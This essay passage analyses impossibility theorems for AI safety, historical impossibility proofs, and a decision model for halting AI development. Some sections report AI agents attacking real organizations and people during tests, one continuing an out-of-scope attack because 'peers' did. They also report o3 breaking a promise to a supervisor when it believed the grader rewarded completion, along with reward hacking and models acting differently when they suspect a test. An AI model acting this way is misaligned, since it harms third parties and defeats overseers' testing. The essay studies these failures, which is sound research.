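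Looking inside a model may provide evidence that its outputs don't. *Position* (2026) argues that AI regulation relies most on behavioral tests for detecting hidden objectives and deception, where those tests are weakest. It cites an experiment that measured the internal activity of reasoning models. A signal that the researchers interpreted as an intention to refuse dropped sharply partway through the reasoning, before the models answered. As Arvan would reply, researchers can observe internal activity, like outputs, in only some situations. But a model that starts lying after a particular event must have some way of detecting that event, and researchers can look for it. They have no guarantee of finding it, because some hidden behavior is undetectable by any efficient test if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

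### Two broader claims of impossibility

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules of good behavior. To teach those rules, Yao reasons, they would need examples from every context, which they could produce only if they already had the list. But the premise that safe learning requires complete examples is doubtful. People often recognize a bad answer that they could not have listed in advance, and systems can generalize from incomplete examples. They may generalize badly, but that risk doesn't make perfect safety logically impossible.

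Yao adds five formal results. One is that safe policies have "measure zero", so a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But developers don't pick policies at random, and a set with measure zero can still be easy to choose from. For example, lines through the origin have measure zero among all straight lines on a graph, but they are easy to draw. Another result is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which again describes the difficulty of the hardest cases.

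The argument relies heavily on Yao's assumption that the acceptable frequency F of an accident that kills N people falls as N grows, so that F × N^α stays below some constant, with α at least 1. If α = 1, a society that accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that kills 10 people would accept 1 in a million for 10,000 deaths, and about 1 in 800 billion for the deaths of all 8 billion people alive. The acceptable error approaches zero only if the possible damage grows without limit. But testing cannot come close to establishing a chance as low as 1 in 800 billion, which would take more than 2 trillion tests without a failure. Yao's premise therefore creates a serious problem for systems that could kill everyone, even though the stronger claim of logical impossibility fails.

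Yao also concludes that no AI system can be "safety-critical" in the engineering sense, because engineers would need a complete list of the ways it could fail. But Katz and colleagues proved specific safety properties of the collision-avoidance networks without such a list, which is some evidence against this view.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a different argument, about systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version of a program into the next. For a suitable Φ, "the next version is safe exactly when this one is" is a property of what the current program computes. An endless loop counts as unsafe here. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe and never turns the endless loop into a safe program, the property is non-trivial. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can then decide in advance, for every program, whether the next change will preserve its safety status.

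The conclusion depends on allowing almost any Φ and demanding an answer for every program. A developer could permit only changes that come with a proof of safety, or stop the system after each change and verify the new version. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the first approach would block safe improvements that have no proof short enough to use, and the second would leave the system idle during verification. The headline claim that nobody can certify general AI as permanently safe also depends on Gumbau Mezquita's definition of a system as "narrow" once its behavior stops changing. Under that definition, a fixed model that could do every human job would count as narrow.

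Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for any fixed schedule of tests, some system passes all of them while violating the rule on every other input. The proof builds this system from the schedule, so it works only if the tests are predictable. A tester who picked inputs at random afterward would expose the system almost immediately. A system that fails on a tiny share of inputs could pass random tests, but the 3/n bound would then limit how often it fails on inputs of the same kind.

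Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second AI to supervise a general AI doesn't help, because a supervisor that could fully understand the general AI would be just as hard to verify. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be a simple program, even if finding the proofs takes a much more powerful one.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Guaranteed Safe AI, a research agenda that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024, relies on such proofs. Developers would write a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification in that model, or bound the probability that it doesn't. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because developers need to find only one useful system with a proof and can discard the rest.

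The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. The proofs about the collision-avoidance networks relate sensor readings to advice. To conclude that two aircraft won't collide, engineers also need to know how accurate the sensors are, how fast each aircraft can turn and whether it will follow the advice. They can get much of this from physics and flight tests. A comparable proof for a chatbot would need a model of how millions of people react to what they read. If that model leaves out a user who combines two harmless answers into something dangerous, the chatbot can cause harm even though the proof is valid.

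Agarwal sees a similar difficulty in any proof that covers a limited set of inputs, since ensuring the set matches real use can be harder than the verification itself. Engineers can sometimes enforce the match, for instance by switching an aircraft back to a simpler control system whenever its speed leaves the range they modeled. It is much harder to detect when a conversation has left the range a model of human behavior covers.

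## When a worst-case theorem applies to a trained system

Verifying a neural network is NP-complete, but that result is about the hardest networks. It didn't prevent engineers from proving useful facts about 45 real collision-avoidance networks. Five questions can help readers decide whether an impossibility result applies to a system that someone plans to train or use.

1. Does it cover every system or only some? To show that no checker handles all programs, a proof needs only one program that defeats each checker. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every policy, so there are no exceptions to look for.
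2. Does it survive a small tolerated error? Proving that a network never outputs more than 0.5 may take longer than anyone can wait. But 300 random inputs without a violation show, with 95% confidence, that it does so on at most about 1% of such inputs.
3. Do its resource limits match ours? If an observer with unlimited data cannot succeed, neither can we, since we have less. If the proof needs the program under examination to have unlimited memory, it may not apply to us, since no real program has that.
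4. Can designers avoid the hard class? Developers choose what they build, and they can often choose something easier to check.
5. Does training push systems toward the hard cases? A program picked at random may be very unlikely to be a hard one. But training searches for high scores, so if the hard cases score well, it can find them even when they are rare.

| Result | Covers | Survives a small error? | Limits like ours? | Way around it | Does training favor hard cases? |
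|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a rational agent's behavior | Every agent | Yes, if the environment changes | Yes | Observe more environments | Unclear |
| Wants of a person of unknown rationality | Every policy | Yes | Yes | A normative assumption | Possibly, if the system can change the person |
| Average utility from pooled comparisons | Some groups | Yes, if a minority has much at stake | Yes | Ask how much people care | Unclear |
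| Feedback from raters who see only part | Some tasks | Sometimes | Yes | Show raters more | Yes, hiding errors scores well |
| Hackable proxies | Almost every proxy | No, it counts any loss | Only if all random policies are available | Limit optimization | Often |
| Debate with judgment as a black box | Some sets of judgments | Yes | Yes | Less delicate arguments | Plausibly |
| Deciding safety for all programs | Some programs | No, if the checker may reject safe ones | No | Systems built for checking | Unclear |
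| Certifying a system from tests alone | Systems that differ outside the tests | Yes, if they recognize tests | Yes | Realistic tests, looking inside | Some evidence |

The two results on inferring preferences from behavior do well on the first three questions, but there are clear ways around them. The result about all programs does badly on those questions. For several of the other results, the last column matters most, and filling it in requires experiments.

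### Is one safe system enough?

Critics of impossibility arguments say that nobody needs a test that works on every AI. Programmers have lived with the halting problem for ninety years because people can reason about most useful software. Similarly, developers need only one system that they can show to be safe. On this view, a theorem would be a reason to stop only if it proved that no useful AI system is safe, or that nobody can show that any of them is. No result in the table proves either claim.

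A theorem that no machine can be both safe and useful would be hard to state. A system that never acts harms nobody, so the theorem would have to define how useful a system must be. It would also arguably prove too much. If a panel of careful people could guide some project safely by answering questions of limited length, a huge table listing the panel's answer to every possible question would work just as well, and a computer can look up entries in a table. So a proof that no machine can guide the project safely would also have to show that no panel can. This is a good argument that safe systems exist, but it doesn't show how to build one, or how to recognize the right table among others that differ from it in a few deadly entries.

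Großmann replies that a general guarantee must also cover rare and difficult cases. This reply is about open-ended deployment, where a system meets situations that nobody listed in advance. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the critics' argument needs only one good system among many possible ones, while Großmann asks how that system behaves in every situation it meets. A proof about a single system could satisfy both sides, but only for the situations the proof covers.

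A system that is safe on its own may not be safe when many copies of it work together. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Organizations of several agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that no study of this kind established that the individual agents started out perfectly aligned, so agents that were proven safe might do better. One company's safe system also does not stop another company from releasing an unsafe one.

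### One failure in a million

Many developers would release a system without any proof if they were, say, 99.9999% sure of each answer. One failure in a million uses still means about a thousand across a billion. If the failures are independent, the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. But copies of one model share their weaknesses. Suppose instead that failures come only in batches, when one trigger reaches a million copies at once. The average can be the same while everything else changes:

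| | Independent failures | Batches of a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one | Practically 100% | 0.1% |
| Number if any happen | About 1,000 | A million or more |

If a shopping assistant sometimes orders the wrong size, a thousand independent failures mean a thousand returns. The first failure should occur after about a million uses, when 99.9% of the uses are still to come. If developers notice it and can fix the cause, they will prevent most of the other failures. Simultaneous failures are much worse for a service such as a payment network, which can absorb scattered errors but not a million at once.

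The comparison reverses when a single failure would be catastrophic and irreversible. Independent failures then make disaster practically certain, while failures that come in batches leave a 99.9% chance of avoiding it. Nobody can learn from the first failure, either. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a billion uses, the failure rate must be about one in 100 billion, and testers would need some 300 billion tests without a failure to establish that. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* mentions commercial aviation's design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but only as an analogy. AI alignment lacks aviation's accident records and well-understood ways of failing.

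Großmann adds that failures can multiply if systems copy themselves or influence each other. If each failure causes 0.9 further failures on average, the original thousand grow to a total of 10,000. If each causes one or more on average, the expected total has no upper limit. The failure rate may also rise over time, because competition can favor behavior that improves performance at the expense of alignment.

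Recent incidents seem to occur in related groups rather than independently. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, one recognized that the attack was out of scope but cited its peers' behavior as a reason to continue, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it" (quoted by Großmann). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four other incidents. A review of 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access found no others of similar severity. That is a rate of less than one in two million, but all four happened in tests built by the same partner, which had told Claude that it had no internet access when a configuration mistake had connected it. Anyone planning another test needs to know how often such incidents happen under those conditions, which the overall rate doesn't show.

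### Whether training rewards the wrong reasons

A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows their intentions and a model that pursues the grader's approval can behave identically. Santos-Grueiro's theorem about tests requires such a pair. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

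In one experiment, two copies of the same model were each trained on a different set of thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by using a restricted tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

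The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because a capable model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. They also set two authorities against each other so that the model could not assume the two agreed. In earlier trials, they had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

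They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also followed the grader's preference more often on trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Its preferences changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict was between users, leadership and EU law, so the model had not simply become easier to influence. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a different model that others had trained to reward hack. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified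 model.

For the last row of the table of theorems, this is direct evidence that training can push a system toward the hard cases. The late o3 kept its promise 91% of the time under one belief, and an evaluator who saw only those runs would have been badly misled. The theorem assumes that evaluators only watch, but Højmark and colleagues got around it by intervening on the model's beliefs, which revealed the difference. Their results come from coding tasks and related tests of honesty, and they do not show how often the released o3, which had safety training, would behave the same way. They also do not suggest that training makes networks harder to verify from their weights or produces programs whose safety is undecidable.

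vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same trend. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it counts against treating that result as a general law.

Evidence about reward hacking is similarly mixed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four games with deliberate loopholes, which the models often learned to exploit without being told to. This supports the "often" in the table's row on proxies. But the model in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* learned many such tricks and showed almost no other misbehavior. It sometimes missed obvious shortcuts, and the researchers concluded that it had learned strategies for particular contexts and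 only a slight general tendency to use them.

### Why a trait spreads when nobody rewards it

A reward function doesn't have to mention the grader for thoughts about the grader to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each training step makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the equation becomes

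change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose half of a model's attempts include a thought about what the grader wants. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others 50%. The covariance between this trait and reward is 0.025 and the average reward is 0.55, so the trait's share rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one step. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches 86% after ten steps. A trait with the same advantage that starts in one attempt in a million needs about 76 steps to reach half. A trait that appears in no attempt has zero covariance with reward, so it can't spread this way. In the paper's simplest experiment, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that correlated positively with reward also became more common and those with a negative correlation became rarer, though the reward function included neither.

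In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 training steps are spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 10 steps of reinforcement, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards may get all 1,000. *Physics of RL* finds the same tendency in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. This is a problem for developers because varied training is also the usual remedy for a model that learns something too narrow.

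The equation also suggests which hard cases are less likely to arise. Arvan's imagined model, which tells the truth until a certain date and then lies, gains no reward during training from its plan to lie, so the plan could become common only by chance or by accompanying something that does earn reward. A reward-seeker could become dishonest without such a plan. If it is honest because it believes the grader wants honesty, it may stop whenever that belief changes.

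### When models recognize a test

Many models now sometimes output statements that they think they are being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often this happened on five safety benchmarks. The rate was about 1% during the initial training on text. It rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply when it learned from comparisons, and rose again during reinforcement learning. It roughly doubled between two versions that differed only by about three weeks of additional reinforcement learning. The post also cites work by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that such awareness makes models look safer than they are.

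Olmo 3 is also the model in which vigji found no growth in reward-seeking. So models may get better at noticing tests, or at least mention them more often, without becoming more reward-seeking.

Counting a model's written remarks about grading will miss some of its awareness of being graded. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model never mentioned grading. In their own tests, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%.

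A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests with live internet access and the usual safeguards off, and in 10 of them AI agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent worked out that GitHub was real but still treated the developers on it as part of the test.

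AISI later replayed the scenario and published the results in October 2026 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said that attacking would be harmful when AISI asked it separately. This failure is therefore closer to MIRI's worry that a system may know what people want without acting on it, and the theorems about inferring what people want don't explain it well. But the replays can't show that the model knowingly attacked a real person, because it may not have believed what AISI told it.

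Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, and they said more often that they were in a test. They may have become less willing to attack anyone, or they may hold back when they suspect they are being watched. Santos-Grueiro's bound shows why the results can't settle which. If tests and real use are equally common and a model always knows which it is in, I is about 0.69, and √(2I) is about 1.18. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out in this case.

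Evaluators could look only at runs where the model showed no suspicion of a test, but a model may suspect one without saying so. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could also measure other tendencies that test awareness obscures. Here, evaluators could train one copy of the model to believe the scenario is a test and another to believe it is real, then compare how often each attacks.

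## How people in other fields have acted on impossibility proofs

People can check whether a theorem's assumptions fit a real system only if someone has noticed those assumptions. In 1967, an impossibility theorem in particle physics ended a line of research because of an assumption that wasn't on its list of conditions.

### Two proofs in physics

Some symmetries in physics are external and concern space and time. For example, an experiment gives the same result if we move it to another place. Others are internal and concern types of particle. The strong nuclear force treats protons and neutrons alike. Dardashti describes how physicists in the 1960s hoped to combine both kinds of symmetry in one structure where each affects the other. Such a structure might explain why protons and neutrons have slightly different masses. It might also group particles with different spins in one family, as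 an early version had done for cases where relativity could be ignored.

Attempts to include relativity failed, and physicists began to prove that they had to fail. Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published the most general proof in 1967. They listed five conditions and showed that any theory meeting them can contain both kinds of symmetry only side by side, with no effect on each other. Physicists largely gave up trying to combine the two.

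Coleman and Mandula had also assumed, without listing it as an assumption, that the symmetries form a Lie algebra, whose basic operation combines two elements A and B as AB − BA. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups of physicists combined the two kinds of symmetry using a more general structure, which also allows AB + BA for some elements. Mathematicians had known this structure since the 1950s. None of the three groups was trying to get around the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it.

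Supersymmetry is mathematically possible, but its discovery did not show that it exists in nature. Experiments have not found the partner particles it predicts, and physicists now explain the masses of protons and neutrons by the quarks inside them.

An earlier proof discouraged research for longer. In 1932, the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that no hidden-variable theory could agree with quantum mechanics. Such a theory adds facts about each particle that determine measurement results in advance, whereas quantum mechanics usually predicts only their probabilities.

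Von Neumann assumed that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even for two quantities that nobody can measure together. This is true in quantum mechanics. But if hidden variables fix every result, the average for a single particle is just its value, so the value of the sum must equal the sum of the values. Suppose we measure a particle's spin in two perpendicular directions, in units where each result is 1 or −1. The sum of the two spins needs its own measurement, which always gives √2 or −√2, but two fixed values that are each 1 or −1 can add up only to 2, 0 or −2.

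Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, argue that von Neumann had no good reason to demand this of each particle. A hidden-variable theory only has to reproduce the rule after averaging over the hidden facts. The philosopher Grete Hermann made this objection in 1935, but it attracted little attention. David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory in 1952, yet two physicists called von Neumann's answer "rather decisive" in 1963. John Bell rediscovered Hermann's objection in 1966, but some researchers kept publishing proofs with closely related errors until at least 1978, according to *Grete Hermann* (2008).

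*Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks 2018) disputes this history, arguing that von Neumann claimed only that a hidden-variable theory must have a fundamentally different structure from quantum mechanics. Bohm's theory fits that description, because measuring a particle in it doesn't generally reveal a property the particle already had. Mermin and Schack respond that von Neumann blamed the wrong assumptions and so greatly overstated what hidden variables would require. On either reading, the proof did not rule out Bohm's theory, and anyone who cited it as settling the question was mistaken. The historians disagree about whether von Neumann made that mistake too.

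### Agreement between unreliable machines

Computer scientists found a way around one of their best-known impossibility theorems within about a year. Suppose a bank keeps its records on five computers, which must agree on whether a payment went through. Messages between them can take any amount of time, and one computer may crash without warning. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1982) that every protocol for this problem might run forever. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008) says the result settled a dispute that had lasted five to ten years.

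In the proof, the system is undecided while both answers are still possible. The proof shows that at least one starting state is undecided, and that from any undecided state, some order of message deliveries leads to another undecided state. With unlucky enough timing, the computers never decide. They can't ignore a computer that stays silent, because it might be slow instead of crashed and might already have acted on a different answer.

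The theorem assumes that the computers follow fixed rules. In 1983, Ben-Or's *Another Advantage of Free Choice* let them use chance. The computers vote in rounds. Each computer adopts an answer if it receives enough votes for it, and otherwise flips a coin to choose its next vote. Eventually the coins agree. If five computers all flip, their coins match one time in 16, so the chance of no match in a hundred such rounds is about 0.2%. The protocol could in principle run forever without reaching a decision, but the probability of that is zero as long as a majority of the computers keep running, even if an opponent who knows everything about the system controls the timing.

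*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways around the theorem: randomness, limits on message delays, services that detect crashed machines, and stronger tools for coordinating machines. Many databases and cloud services now use agreement protocols that never let machines settle on different answers but may stall when the network is unreliable. Their designers still cannot get everything they wanted, but they can choose which failure to accept.

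### Hiding how a program works

Cryptographers have long wanted a way to scramble a program so that it still works but nobody can understand its code. A company could then distribute software that contains secrets. In the strongest version of this goal, the scrambled code reveals nothing more than running the program would. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program.

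Their counterexample, in outline, is a program that contains two long secret numbers. If someone enters the first number, the program outputs the second. If someone enters a program, it runs that program on the first number and outputs 1 if the result is the second. It outputs 0 in every other case. Someone who can only run the program will almost certainly never guess the first number and will see only zeros, but someone who has the code, however scrambled, can enter the program into itself and get a 1.

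Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which one a scrambled version came from. It wasn't obvious that this was possible or useful. In 2013, Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate method, and other researchers showed that many cryptographic tools could be built on this weaker guarantee. Attackers broke several early methods. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a method that is secure if several well-studied mathematical assumptions hold, though it was far too slow for practical use.

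The weaker definition gave researchers a goal for those two decades. The original theorem still holds, so some programs can't be hidden in the strongest sense.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

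Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that such criteria generally conflict. An invented example shows why. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend in each of two groups, and 75% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 300 | 120 |
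| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. Unless the groups have the same overall reoffending rate or the tool makes no mistakes, at least one of the three measures must differ between them.

People can't avoid the conflict this theorem describes, so they have to choose which kind of fairness matters more. A judge comparing two defendants may want the same score to mean the same risk, while a defendant who faces jail because of a wrong prediction may care more about equal error rates. The proof doesn't show which of them is right, and courts went on using risk scores. People who wanted courts to abandon the scores needed other arguments, such as that arrest records partly reflect where police choose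 to patrol.

### Which proofs stopped work

| Proof | First way around it | What gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1932 | 1952 | A rule about averages |
| Coleman and Mandula, 1967 | 1971 | An unstated choice of algebra |
| Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1982 | 1983 | Certainty of finishing |
| Barak and colleagues, 2001 | 2013 (candidate) | The strongest definition of secrecy |
| Conflicting fairness criteria, 2016 | None | One of the criteria |

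The three proofs in computing redirected research, whereas the two in physics discouraged work that could have continued, although Dieks would dispute this for von Neumann's. One likely reason is that in computing, a weaker result was still useful. A bank can use a protocol that almost certainly finishes, but a physicist who wants to know whether hidden variables exist has no similar weaker result to settle for. Engineers had also chosen many of their own assumptions and could change them, while physicists were making assumptions about nature. AI safety involves both kinds of assumption, because developers can decide which systems to build but not how people's wants lead to their actions.

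None of the five proofs stopped a technology. This doesn't show that a future proof is unlikely to, because the five cases are a selection and can't provide a base rate. Proofs that people later got around make better stories than proofs that ended a search. For example, Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. Mathematicians accepted the proof and moved on, so there is little more to tell.

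### Igniting the atmosphere

The closest case to a halt comes from the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs. But the physicists there were trying to show that a catastrophe was impossible, rather than asking whether safety was impossible.

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that a bomb could heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. They kept working on the bomb while they tried to calculate the risk, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

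Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that every collision with enough energy would cause fusion and release the largest possible amount of energy. Even then, the air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it, and the reaction would die out.

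A factor of 1.6 is small, but it applies only at temperatures of billions of degrees. *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 post about the calculation, estimates that the Trinity bomb had about a hundred-millionth of the energy needed to heat a large enough ball of air to those temperatures. Other ways of losing energy would widen the margin. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates in the 1950s and found them lower than the report had assumed. The report's main guesses were deliberately pessimistic, so correcting them strengthened its conclusion.

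The argument that the air would not ignite was still not a complete proof. Wiescher and Langanke point out that, without measurements, nobody could call ignition impossible before the test. The 1946 report mentions a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some more complicated way and recommends further work.

Compton's risk limit is the best-known part of the story and the least certain. In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton claimed to have decided in advance not to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was more than three in a million. He said the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future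 generations.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, since the 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up, and called it "far, far too large". But Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that he probably did give the number and considered a risk of that size roughly acceptable in wartime.

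A figure that small would also have to allow for mistakes in the argument, a problem *Probing the Improbable* (2008) examines. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that the physicists had made a serious error, and one chance in 100 of disaster if they had. That alone gives a risk of ten in a million, over three times Compton's reported limit, however low the calculated risk was.

In a comment on "Pacing the Frontier", the 2026 open letter from AI company employees, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao wrote that people on the Manhattan Project had gone ahead with a test they thought might ignite the atmosphere, and feared that an arms race would lead AI developers to take similar risks. The post about the calculation calls it entirely false that the physicists were unsure whether everyone would die. The post is right that they had strong reasons to expect no ignition, but "entirely false" goes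 too far, given the missing measurements and the possibility that the report left open.

The physicists could also name the disaster they feared and calculate what it would require. If fusion had heated the air faster than radiation cooled it, they would have had a specific reason to cancel the test. A proof that nobody can certify an AI system as safe gives no such reason by itself, because it doesn't identify a disaster or show that one is likely.

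## How evidence of infeasibility should enter a decision to halt

Whether an impossibility proof justifies a halt depends on how much people would gain from a safe system, how much they would lose in a catastrophe, and how likely the proof is to apply to the system in question. A simple model combines these three factors.

### A threshold for stopping

Suppose a developer can build a powerful system now or give up for good. A safe system is worth V, a catastrophe costs L, and stopping is worth 0. If p is the chance that the system is safe, building it is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average. That is better than stopping only if

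p > L/(V + L)

If V and L are equal, p must be above 50%. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good, p must be above 90%.

The developer could also pause, work on safety and build later. A pause that costs c and raises the chance of safety from p to p′ is better than building now if

(p′ − p)(V + L) > c

With V = L = 100, raising p from 80% to 90% increases the expected value of building by 20, so a pause that achieves this is worthwhile if the delay loses less than 20. Raising p from 10% to 30% increases the expected value by 40, but the developer still shouldn't build, because 30% is below the minimum that justifies building.

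Now suppose someone publishes a theorem that would make safety impossible if it applied to this system. Let a be the developer's credence that it applies, and p₀ the chance of safety if it doesn't. Then

p = (1 − a)p₀

With p₀ = 80% and V = L, the theorem changes the decision only if a is above 0.375. Other stakes give very different answers:

| Size of L | p must exceed | Credence a needed to stop, if p₀ = 80% | If p₀ = 95% |
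|---|---|---|---|
| V/4 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| V | 50% | 0.375 | 0.47 |
| 3V | 75% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 9V | 90% | Stop already | 0.05 |

When p₀ is just above the threshold, even a slim chance that the theorem applies is enough to change the decision. But the estimate of p₀ has to exclude the theorem. Someone whose p₀ of 80% already reflects doubts about whether safety is possible would count those doubts twice by adjusting it for the theorem.

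Most impossibility results in AI safety rule out only a guarantee, so if one applies, the chance of safety is some number r above zero. The overall chance of safety is then p = (1 − a)p₀ + ar, where a is the credence that the result applies and p₀ is the chance of safety if it doesn't. If the gain from a safe system (V) equals the loss from an unsafe one (L), stopping is justified only when p is below 50%. With p₀ = 80% and r = 60%, p stays above 50% even if the result certainly applies. With r = 40%, stopping is justified only if a is above 0.75. Rice's theorem gives no reason to lower the chance that any particular program is safe, so for that theorem r = p₀.

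### How far to trust that a theorem applies

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg wrote *Probing the Improbable* about reports that put the chance of a catastrophe close to zero. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the report's argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A). Even if its argument implies that X is impossible, P(X) can be above zero, because the argument may be flawed. Ord and colleagues note that the same doubt also lowers extremely high estimates. A proof that safety is impossible therefore doesn't make catastrophe certain, and the developer still has to estimate a.

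"Probing the Improbable" says an argument is sound if its background theory is adequate, the model built from that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. The physicists behind the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left the breakup of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because his theory was inadequate, as nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

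Calculation errors are a serious worry in ordinary risk estimates, and Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of about one in 1,000 for each simple calculation. Impossibility proofs are usually much less prone to such errors, because many are short and a computer can check some of them. Most of the doubt should be about the model, specifically whether "safe", "agent" and "observe" mean the same thing in the theorem as they do for the system somebody plans to build. Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables had this kind of problem, since his algebra was correct but the conditions he imposed on hidden variables were not justified.

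Suppose we give the theory behind a theorem a 99% chance of being adequate, the proof a 99% chance of being correct, and the model a 20% chance of fitting our system. Multiplying these gives a ≈ 0.196. If a computer then checks the proof, a rises only to 0.198. If we learn more about the system and raise the model's chance to 60%, a rises to about 0.59, enough to change the decision in the example with V = L.

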